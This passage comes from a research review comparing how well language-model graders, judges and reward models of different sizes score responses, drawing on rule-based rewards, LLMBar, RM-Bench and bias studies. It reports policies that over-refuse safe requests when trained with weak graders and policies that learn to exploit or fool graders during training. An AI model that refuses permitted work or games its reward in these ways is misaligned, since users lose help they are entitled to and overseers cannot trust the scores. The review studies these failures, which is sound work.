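| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Answers the request in full | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |

On 14 of the 21 statements, XSmall's and Small's accuracies add up to within about two points of 100%, as they would if one grader always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no". Small's accuracy of over 90% on threats and disallowed content therefore probably reflects how rare these traits are in the Gold set. Medium's accuracy is within half a point of Small's on eight statements, so it also seems to give the same answer every time on those.

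These near-constant answers also show roughly how often each statement is true. A grader that always gave the more common answer to each statement would score about 77%, slightly more than Medium. By that standard, only Large clearly based its answers on the responses for most statements. Medium showed some skill on a few, such as whether a response answers part of the request, where it scored 77% and Small scored 35%. Even Large would have done slightly better on "adds content beyond a brief refusal" by always giving the more common answer.

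The 43.8% probably makes the small graders look worse than they were, because it depends on a threshold. For their automated evaluations, Mu and colleagues turned each statement's probability into a yes or no using a cut-off tuned on the Gold set. A cut-off tuned for XSmall could never have scored below 50%, because it could always have been set to give the more common answer every time. The accuracy table must therefore use either a fixed cut-off or one tuned for a different grader. If XSmall gave threats a probability of 95% where they occurred and 80% where they did not, a cut-off of 50% would mark every case as a threat and score about 3%, even though XSmall could tell the two cases apart.

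### When several statements must all be right

A rule usually depends on several statements, so errors compound, much as they do in Schaeffer and colleagues' example of getting five tokens in a row right. If a rule depends on five statements and errors are independent, a grader that is 75% accurate on each statement gets all five right 24% of the time, and one that is 94% accurate does so 73% of the time.

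Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confusing response probably misleads the grader on several statements at once. Without assuming independence, the 94% grader gets all five statements right between 70% and 94% of the time, and the 75% grader between 0% and 75% of the time, a much wider range.

OpenAI's definition of an ideal hard refusal involves 14 statements. The response must apologise, state an inability to comply and add nothing else, and it must avoid eleven faults, such as insults or references to a safety policy. Multiplying Large's accuracies on these 14 statements gives 41%, so even the best grader would often misjudge at least one. The same product for Medium is well under 1%.

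Training needs less than this, because the reward only has to rank a better response above a worse one. The researchers measured how often the total reward was higher for a flawed response than for the ideal one.

| Desired response | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Soft refusal | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Comply | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

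Small was right on only 68% of statements, yet it ranked hard refusals correctly over 99% of the time. The fitted weights explain much of this. They apply to probabilities, so a grader that answers "no" to everything is still useful if it gives "yes" a higher probability when the trait is present. In the burglary example, a grader that gives "is judgmental" a probability of 5% for the short refusal and 30% for the lecture would be marked wrong on the lecture, but a weight of −10 would put the short refusal ahead by the 2.5 points needed.

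The pairs were also easy. A language model had written each flawed response to show particular faults, and the researchers had checked for those faults with the rule graders themselves and other filters, so the graders were tested on faults that a grader had already found. Responses that a policy writes in training are presumably less clear-cut.

### The effect of grader size on refusals

Mu and colleagues also trained Medium-sized policies that differed only in the size of the grader. They plot the results but give no table of figures. Safety, the share of responses without disallowed content, was about the same across grader sizes. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests. The share of hard refusals in the ideal style was high with the smallest grader, lower with the middle ones and high again with the largest.

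According to the researchers, a small grader mainly rewards refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well but refuses too often. A somewhat better grader teaches it to refuse less, but only the largest can also judge style.

The ranking errors fit the first half of this account. XSmall's reward was wrong on 5% of the hard-refusal comparisons but on 33% of those where the assistant should have complied, so a policy would learn to refuse dangerous requests much more reliably than to answer safe ones. The ranking errors don't explain why style got worse at the middle sizes, since those on hard refusals fall steadily with size. A possible explanation is that Medium misjudged whether the response stated an inability to comply in 71% of cases and whether it added content in 90%. Both matter for the style of a hard refusal, and the weights can compensate only if the underlying probabilities still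 differ between good and bad responses.

The dip in the middle could also be partly due to chance. The researchers note that results after reinforcement learning vary considerably, and they averaged over five checkpoints near the end of training. They don't mention repeated runs with the same grader, and four sizes are few for establishing a U-shaped curve. The fall in over-refusal is easier to believe, because the ranking errors predict it.

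A developer who checked such a policy only for unsafe responses would see no difference between the smallest grader and the largest. The small grader gives worse results for users with safe requests, such as the one in the paper who asked for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The policy trained on human comparisons refused to answer that question.

### Prompts tuned on the test responses

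The researchers wrote and revised the graders' prompts by hand using the same 518 responses on which they report accuracy. They describe classifying all of the Gold data, studying the mistakes and revising the prompt, usually several times. The paper's appendix splits the 518 responses into 351 for training and 167 for testing, but the accuracy tables do not report the two parts separately. The notes to OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) confirm that the set was used for both tuning and measurement.

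OpenAI does not say which grader it used while tuning the prompts. It was almost certainly Large, which OpenAI used by default for training and automated evaluation. If so, Large's 93.6% is somewhat inflated, and the comparison across sizes is distorted more, because the smaller graders had to use prompts that suited a much larger model. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with PaLM 2 XS. Tuning the prompts separately for each size would have given a fairer comparison, probably with a smaller gap between large and small graders.

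The paper gives sizes only as ratios, which makes the curve hard to apply to other models. Small's 0.1% of Large's compute cannot be converted into a parameter count, and "effective" compute presumably includes some adjustment for training efficiency that the paper does not describe. A developer choosing between open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters can learn from the curve only that a grader with 0.5% of a GPT-4-sized model's compute was not good enough in 2024.

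The accuracy figures are also for grading single responses, whereas the judges in the Anthropic and Google studies chose between two. Grading one response at a time removes position bias, and length bias can affect the grader only through its answers to particular statements. It also means that the 93.6% accuracy is not comparable with PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement with human raters. OpenAI chose statements with clear answers, and it describes the method as harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging essays.

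### Rule grading with open models

OpenAI released the 518 labelled responses and the final prompts in 2024, so anyone could run a family of open models on them and plot accuracy against parameter count. No one seems to have published such a test. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also uses rule scores, rating pairs of responses on the five of 100 safety rules that separated them best, but its aim was to choose rules well, not to compare graders of different sizes.

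The closest substitute comes from NVIDIA's *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), for which experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote criteria for long reports and marked whether each report met each criterion. The graders saw one report and one criterion at a time, and those that were not reasoning models answered with a single token, yes or no. The score was macro-F1, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, so a grader that always gives the same answer cannot score above 50%. The table shows the scores of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models and by how many points, on average, each credited more criteria than the experts did.

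| Llama grader (parameters) | Macro-F1 | Criteria credited compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 45.7 | +34 points |
| 3 billion | 66.2 | +13 points |
| 8 billion | 73.2 | 0 points |
| 70 billion | 75.4 | −4 points |
| 405 billion | 77.0 | +9 points |

Most of the improvement comes between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and another fiftyfold increase adds only about 4 points. The smallest grader scored about as well as one that always gives the same answer and leaned strongly towards "yes", much like XSmall. Its successor in the next size up also leaned towards "yes". Two other small graders, GPT-4.1-nano and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model retrained by NVIDIA, were too strict and marked too few criteria as met.

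Better post-training improved accuracy about as much as extra size did. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.7, almost the same as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Written reasoning helped the smallest models most. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored 63.2 with minimal reasoning and 75.4 with a little more. With low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same, at 77.5 and 77.3.

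The curve may be flat above 8 billion parameters partly because the criteria in ProfBench mostly ask whether a report states a particular fact or conclusion, which a modest model can check by finding the passage. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found a higher threshold on quality and security tasks, where several open judges of 32 billion parameters or more agreed strongly with people, along with a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. Prompt guidance, such as examples of how to judge, helped most models of 14 billion parameters or more, but most smaller models could not use it. OpenAI's prompts depended on this kind of guidance, which may be another reason its small graders did badly.

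Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared graders with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on medical and scientific answers. GPT-OSS-120B matched the majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, and GPT-OSS-20B matched it on 90% in medicine and 91% in science. The sixfold difference in size changed agreement by less than two points. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more total parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, matched the majority on only 62% and 68%, and nearly all of its errors were marking criteria as met when the panel had rejected them.

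The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. This resembles OpenAI's ablation, although the two graders differ in more than size. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked midway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

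GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same. In a third of cases, the criterion had two required elements and the grader accepted a response with only one. Mu and colleagues had tried to avoid such errors by splitting instructions into single statements, after noticing that models were more accurate on those. The drawback of splitting is that errors then compound across statements instead of within one.

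The two graders were closer when measured against human experts. GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel models, with macro-F1 scores of about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 3 to 7 points lower. That gap on a static test still accompanied very different training outcomes, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2 judges, because the policy had hundreds of steps to learn to exploit the weaker grader's mistakes.

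Size alone may not protect a grader from being exploited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes an experiment in which policies learned to exploit judges of every size tested when the judges did not write out their reasoning. When the judges did reason in writing, the policies learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as a check. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% in balanced accuracy, a measure on which giving the same answer every time scores 50%.

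The best current models do well on ordinary criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), nine models scored above 90 at checking criteria for research reports, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.7, followed by the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Scores varied more on coding tasks, where the grader had to follow tool outputs and project constraints through a long record of an agent's work. The best score there was 89.4, from GPT-5.4.

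## Pairs in which the worse answer looks better

The Anthropic and Google tests contained an unknown number of conflict pairs, so a judge could have done well on them by following its generic preference. Other researchers have built tests that consist mostly of such pairs. In these pairs, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more engaging, so a judge that goes by appearances will choose it. In this section, size means parameter count, where the developer has published one.

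### How LLMBar's pairs mislead a judge

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one response follows the user's instruction and the other does not. They drew the 100 "Natural" pairs from existing human-preference datasets, correcting or discarding pairs so that one response in each was objectively better. For the other 319 pairs, the "Adversarial" set, they looked for wrong responses likely to appeal to a judge.

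The largest adversarial group is the 134 "Neighbor" pairs. For each pair, the researchers took an instruction and searched the same dataset for one that was similar but not equivalent. The correct response was a weak 7-billion-parameter model's answer to the original instruction. The wrong response was an existing answer to the similar instruction, usually from a stronger model. For example, the original instruction might ask for three vegetarian dishes for a dinner party, and the similar one for three impressive dishes. The stronger model's answer has elegant descriptions but includes a leg of lamb, while the weak model's answer is a plain list of three vegetarian dishes. A judge that checks both answers against the original instruction has to choose the plain list.

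For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 pairs, GPT-4 directly wrote an attractive but unhelpful response, and the researchers made the last 46 by hand.

The researchers then removed the easy pairs. Four judges built on ChatGPT compared each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts, and they dropped the pair if most verdicts were right. The researchers checked the remaining pairs by hand. On a sample of 80 pairs, two researchers who had not worked on the set chose the same response 94% of the time.

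The table shows the accuracy of five judges that answered without written reasoning. The last column adds a few general rules to the prompt.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 80.8% |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 82.0% | 60.7% | 65.2% |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 37.1% |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 79.0% | 32.0% | 30.6% |

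All five judges did much better than guessing on the Natural pairs, so they could tell good responses from bad ones in ordinary cases. On the adversarial pairs, ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B were wrong about two thirds of the time. This was nearly certain to happen with ChatGPT, because the researchers kept only pairs that ChatGPT judges had mostly gotten wrong. LLaMA-2-70B was not used in the filtering but did just as badly, so it probably shares ChatGPT's preferences.

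### Why a score below 50% reveals a preference

A judge that can't tell two responses apart will score about 50%. A judge that scores 20% must be detecting some difference between the responses and using it to choose the wrong one. Reversing all its verdicts would give 80% accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and reported how often the judge chose the same response both times. If a is the accuracy over both orders and g is this agreement rate, the judge got a share a − (1 − g)/2 of the pairs right in both orders. Multiplying this share by the 134 Neighbor pairs gives whole numbers.

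| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79 | 41 | 14 |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 49 | 46 | 39 |
| Falcon-180B | 20 | 35 | 79 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17 | 100 | 17 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 6 | 92 | 36 |
| Random guessing (expected) | 34 | 34 | 67 |

LLaMA-2-70B chose the worse response in both orders on 100 pairs and the better response in both orders on 17. Chance cannot explain such a lopsided result, and neither can position bias, which would have put the pairs in the last column. The judge consistently preferred the better-looking response.

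Falcon-180B scored higher than LLaMA-2-70B on these pairs (44% versus 19%), but its choice depended on the order of the two answers for 79 of them. When Falcon wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its choice changed with the order on 84% of the pairs and its accuracy was exactly 50%. Some developers discard verdicts that change with the order, which would remove most of Falcon's data. It would keep 117 of LLaMA-2-70B's verdicts, 100 of them wrong.

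LLMBar does not show which surface feature misled a judge, because the wrong responses may have a better tone or format, more detail, or all of these.

### Rules that contradict the judge's taste

The added rules told the judge to put faithful execution of the instruction ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, and to accept neither more nor less than the instruction asked for. On the adversarial pairs, these rules work like a principle that contradicts the generic preference. On the Neighbor pairs, the judges that were already most accurate gained the most from them. The rules raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64% to 79% and PaLM 2's from 51% to 63%, but LLaMA-2-70B's only from 19% to 25% and ChatGPT's from 18% to 19%.

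Zeng and colleagues also tried instructions that deliberately asked for an unhelpful response. With the rules in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly chose the unhelpful response 97.5% of the time, PaLM 2 80.5% and LLaMA-2-70B only 5.9%. All three scored above 98% on a companion set called "Normal", presumably the same questions without the request to be unhelpful. LLaMA-2-70B therefore almost always chose the helpful response, ignoring the clause that asked for an unhelpful one.

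ChatGPT's results on the unhelpful requests give reason to doubt that size explains this. The March 2023 version scored 84.7% and the June version 20.3%, although OpenAI presumably did not change the model's size much in between. The March version also fell to 29.7% when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. The researchers had again filtered these pairs against ChatGPT, which may have affected the two versions differently.

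GPT-4 also did poorly on another group of pairs, in which the instruction imposed a strict constraint on the wording that the plainer response met and the more polished one broke. It chose correctly 46.6% of the time, and PaLM 2, which had beaten chance on the main adversarial set, 19.1%. Language models are poor at satisfying such constraints and presumably also at checking them. A judge can therefore apply one clause almost perfectly but judge another by appearance, because it can't tell which response satisfies it.

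On base-9 addition problems, GPT-4 chose the correct sum 21.3% of the time with the plain rules and 93.5% of the time when it first wrote its own criteria and its own answer to compare against.

Zeng and colleagues did not test any family of judges at several sizes, and larger models did not consistently do better in comparisons across families. Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to grade responses, scored 47.7% on the adversarial pairs by itself and 59.7% when it had a reference answer written by GPT-4. With the reference answer, it beat two general models that were 5 and 14 times its size. The best GPT-4 judge reached 82.8%, compared with 95% agreement between the human experts.

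### RM-Bench and its "hard" setting

In LLMBar, the right and wrong responses usually come from different models and differ in many ways at once. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controls these differences. GPT-4o wrote both responses in about four fifths of the pairs. In the rest, which concern harmful requests, it wrote the correct refusal, and an uncensored Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the harmful answer. GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, bold type and lists. For a question about Schrödinger's cat, the correct response in all three styles says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says that it illustrates quantum entanglement.

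The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For each prompt, the model under test compares each of three versions of the correct response with each of three versions of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons. In three of these, both responses have the same style, and Liu and colleagues call accuracy on them "normal". In three others, the correct response has the more elaborate style ("easy"), and in the last three the wrong response does ("hard"). All the hard comparisons are therefore conflict pairs for a model that favors elaborate responses. On general knowledge, the concise correct responses average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489.

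Liu and colleagues tested reward models, not judges that read a principle. A reward model trained on human choices learns a generic preference, so the benchmark measures how much that preference depends on style. It can't tell us whether a written principle would change the verdict.

One family appears at two sizes among the 20 best reward models. The table compares it with four others.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | Pull of style (b) |
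|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% | 0.59 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% | 0.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 0.46 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.36 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 10.7 billion | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −0.16 |

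The last column comes from the same kind of model as the one for Kundu and colleagues' "No" habit. Let d be how strongly a reward model favours the correct response for its content, and b how strongly it favours the more elaborate one. In units of the random variation between comparisons,

easy = Φ(d + b), normal = Φ(d), hard = Φ(d − b)

so b is half the difference between Φ⁻¹(easy) and Φ⁻¹(hard). The estimate is rough because the accuracies average over four very different subjects.

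The larger InternLM2 model gained 5.6 points on the hard comparisons and lost 2.8 on the easy ones. Its normal accuracy hardly changed, so it recognised errors about as well as the smaller model, but style influenced it less. The average over all comparisons rose by only 1.2 points, which hides most of the effect of the extra size. This is a single pair of models, and they may differ in more than size.

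Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, has the smallest positive b in the table, but URM-LLaMa-3.1 has the same b as InternLM2, which has 20 billion parameters, more than twice as many. Among the other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, b is as high as 0.86. Differences in training change b at least as much as an increase from 7 to 20 billion parameters does.

The hard score should not be used on its own, as SOLAR's results show. SOLAR has the highest hard score of the 20 models but does worse on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, so it seems to favour plain, short responses. A judge with this bias would also score very well on a test in which the better response was always the plainer one.

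The formula also explains the worst results. Skywork's reward model got 28.4% of hard comparisons right in mathematics and 30.7% in code. When a reward model doesn't detect the error in a calculation, d is close to zero and its choice depends mostly on style. With b at 0.66 and d at zero, the formula gives a hard accuracy of 25%. In safety, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other answers it, the same model's average accuracy was 95.7%.

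These failures affect training. Liu and colleagues compared policies trained with four reward models that differed only in their training data. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on general knowledge produced policies that relied less on style to win comparisons. Four models are too few to show how strong this relationship is. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, reports the same three accuracies.

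### Measuring length bias against human choices

RM-Bench is designed to make length misleading, but in ordinary data the longer response is often better. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured length bias relative to human preferences. In an earlier test, Zheng and colleagues padded lists by repeating items. GPT-4 preferred the padded list less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred it over 90% of the time. Strong judges can easily spot repetition, so the test may have made GPT-4 look almost free of length bias.

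Saito and colleagues began with three creative tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. An open model with 7 billion parameters wrote 100 responses to each task, and GPT-4 compared pairs of them, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 generally preferred the longer response, and almost always did so when the difference in word count was large. This alone does not show a bias, because the longer responses may have been better.

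They then gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 pairs of conversations from Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. When people had chosen the longer response, the judges usually agreed. When people had chosen the shorter one, agreement was low because the judges still tended to pick the longer one. Saito and colleagues summarise the difference as

V = P(judge disagrees | person chose shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose longer)

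A judge that always picks the longer response has V = 1, and one that guesses has V = 0. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428 and GPT-4 scored 0.328. At GPT-4's score, a judge that disagreed with people on 15% of the pairs where people chose the longer response would disagree on about 48% of the pairs where people chose the shorter one. GPT-4, the stronger judge, was less biased than GPT-3.5, but by a much smaller margin than with the padded lists. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the two models, and they also differ in generation.

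V somewhat overstates the bias because human choices contain errors. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and people choose the wrong response 20% of the time. A perfect judge would then disagree with them on 14% of the pairs where they chose the longer response and 27% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one, so its V would be 0.13 even though it has no bias. If the longer response were better in 70% of pairs, its V would be 0.27, not far below GPT-4's score. The gap between the two judges is more informative than either value, since human errors inflated both.

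Whether a judge favors longer or shorter answers can also depend on the task. Saito and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, grading summaries one at a time, gave shorter ones higher marks for faithfulness and coverage. A fixed penalty for length would then make some verdicts worse.

### Three sizes of Qwen 3

The cleanest comparison of small judges is in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, by Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025). They tested Qwen 3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on four categories of RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and showed every pair in both orders. Most of the pairs in the "Chat Hard" category come from LLMBar. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of an immediate verdict on the left and of reasoning mode (called "thinking" mode in the paper) on the right.

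| Category | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% / 83.0% | 86.5% / 93.0% | 95.1% / 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% / 46.6% | 46.6% / 60.1% | 60.1% / 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% / 48.1% | 71.6% / 71.7% | 84.2% / 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% / 70.3% | 65.8% / 86.9% | 77.1% / 96.1% |

Accuracy rose with size in every category, but the smallest judges' accuracy depended on the kind of pair. With immediate verdicts, going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters added 22 points on ordinary chat but only 2 on Chat Hard. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge had learned what a good response usually looks like but still couldn't reliably reject a worse one that looked good. Its score on the misleading pairs alone was probably below its overall Chat Hard score of 46.6%, because Chat Hard also includes LLMBar's Natural pairs.

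On Chat Hard, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge scored 78.8% with thinking mode on. GPT-4 scored about 76% on all of LLMBar's pairs in 2023 with a plain prompt. The two sets of pairs are not identical, and LLMBar had been public for about two years, so Qwen 3 may have seen some of it in training. Still, the size a judge needs to choose the better answer over a misleading one has evidently fallen a long way since LLaMA-2-70B.

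Jayarao and colleagues also gave the judges rubrics, which are written criteria for each category. The safety rubrics described what a correct refusal contains and penalised both hedging and refusing harmless requests. The table shows by how many points the rubrics raised or lowered the accuracy of immediate verdicts.

| Category | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +7.0 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
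| Chat Hard | +0.2 | +3.1 | +8.8 |
| Safety | −3.8 | +12.9 | +11.2 |
| Reasoning | +0.2 | −2.4 | +1.5 |

On safety, the smallest judge did slightly worse with the written criteria, while the two larger ones improved by over 11 points. On Chat Hard, the benefit grew steadily with size. These results are some of the most direct evidence on when judges begin to use written instructions, and they place the threshold for these safety rubrics between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Seven worked examples raised the smallest judge's safety accuracy by 10 points, so it benefited from examples in a way it did not from a description. However, the researchers wrote the rubrics for each part of the benchmark, and a judge may benefit less from a principle written without its test pairs in mind.

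They also tested the 4-billion-parameter judge on a sample of 1,000 comparisons, measuring how often its verdict stayed the same after they added a misleading cue to the prompt or changed the responses.

| What changed | Verdict unchanged, immediate | Verdict unchanged, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A longer version of the wrong response | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Order of the two responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
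| A claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A demographic identity for one assistant | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant remark about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| A name such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Length misled the judge more than any other cue. On the Chat Hard pairs, lengthening the wrong response changed about 40% of immediate verdicts, compared with 12% in the reasoning category, where the judge could often check the answer. Thinking mode reduced the effect of every cue. In LLMBar, by contrast, written reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%, and Zeng and colleagues noticed that its arguments often favoured the more attractive response. The results probably differ because Qwen 3's developers trained it to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4 in 2023 was not built to do.

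The 4-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict with the order of the answers in about 17% of cases, close to the 18% for Google's largest PaLM 2 labeller. Later and larger judges are not necessarily more stable, as the frequent reversals in *LLMAdBench* and *BayesJudge* showed. Those comparisons may have been closer than RewardBench's, but the reversals show that a more capable judge can still depend on the order when it has little other basis for choosing.

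### Self-preference can grow with size

A judge may also favour its own writing. Earlier studies had found that larger models do this more, but larger models also write better responses, so the preference could be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated bias from justified preference by using questions with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 exam questions from MMLU and a set of short programming tasks. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders.

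They then looked at the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if the other model's answer is correct. The harmful rate is how often the judge chose its own answer when the other model's was correct. The table shows this rate for each subject and, for mathematics, how often the judge chose the correct answer.

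| Judge | Accuracy, mathematics | Harmful rate, mathematics | Harmful rate, MMLU | Harmful rate, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
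| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.2% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models were much more accurate but also more likely to choose their own wrong answers over another model's right ones. At 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 chose its own wrong solution to a mathematics problem in 86% of cases where the other model's was right. This share, called the harmful rate, doesn't depend on size alone. Llama's harmful rate in mathematics rose little from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Gemma's fell slightly with size on two of the three subjects. Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size as Llama-3.1-70B, had a harmful rate of 73.4% on MMLU and 44.1% on programming.

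The larger models can have a higher harmful rate and still give fewer harmful verdicts, because they made fewer mistakes. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem that only one model had solved, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The 72B model's harmful rate also comes from few problems. It was exactly 100% against five of the seven other models, probably from a handful of cases each, and Chen and colleagues gave every opponent equal weight in the average. The MMLU figures should be steadier. The 3-billion-parameter model is difficult to place on the curve because it chose its own answer in only 1.7% of all mathematics comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful rate of 57.5% unless the two measures treat ties differently.

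The harmful rate also combines two possible causes. A judge may favour its own style, or it may favour any response that reaches the same wrong answer it did. The problems that a 72-billion-parameter model fails are the hardest ones for it, so it would probably misjudge them whoever had written the answer. Having the judge compare two responses from other models, one with the judge's own mistake and one with the correct answer, would help to separate these causes.

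Reasoning in writing before the verdict lowered the harmful rate, which is consistent with many wrong verdicts being hasty repetitions of the original mistake. In mathematics, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek's reasoning model built on the same 32-billion-parameter base had a rate of 34.6%.

In AI feedback, both responses usually come from the policy, so a judge's preference for its own writing doesn't favour either one, as Saito and colleagues point out. But if the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge will tend to prefer whichever response contains an error it would have made itself, and the policy will learn to make that error more often.

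## General reward-model benchmarks across judge sizes

LLMBar and RM-Bench consist largely of pairs built to mislead. Developers choosing a judge or reward model usually look first at broader benchmarks, which mix easy and hard comparisons from several subjects. RewardBench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 are three such benchmarks with published scores for models of several sizes. In this section, size means parameter count for open models and the developer's tier for commercial ones.

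### Where the right answers come from

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark made for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, so guessing scores 50%. Most of the pairs come from existing datasets, and people verified which response was better. The Chat category often pairs a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's, and a rough sense of quality is enough to choose correctly. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, of which 419 come from LLMBar. The Safety category contains dangerous requests, where refusing is correct, and 250 harmless requests with alarming words, where refusing is wrong. The Reasoning category pairs correct code or mathematics with a version that contains an error. The two versions of code often differ by only one or two tokens.

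For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted pairs too difficult for crowdworkers to label reliably. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs consists of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, labeled using known solutions or, for programming, automatic checks of the code. Because GPT-4o wrote both responses, they have much the same style and almost the same average length (562 tokens for correct responses and 561 for incorrect ones). A length bias therefore has little effect on a judge's accuracy, and the benchmark tests almost entirely whether judges can identify the correct response.

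Random guessing scores 25% on JudgeBench, which uses the stricter swap rule, so GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with a simple prompt is well above guessing. Tan and colleagues describe that score as no better than guessing because they compare their results with a guessing level of 50%.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) went from two responses to four, of which only one is correct, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The answer key has a different source in each category:

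| Category | Prompts | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
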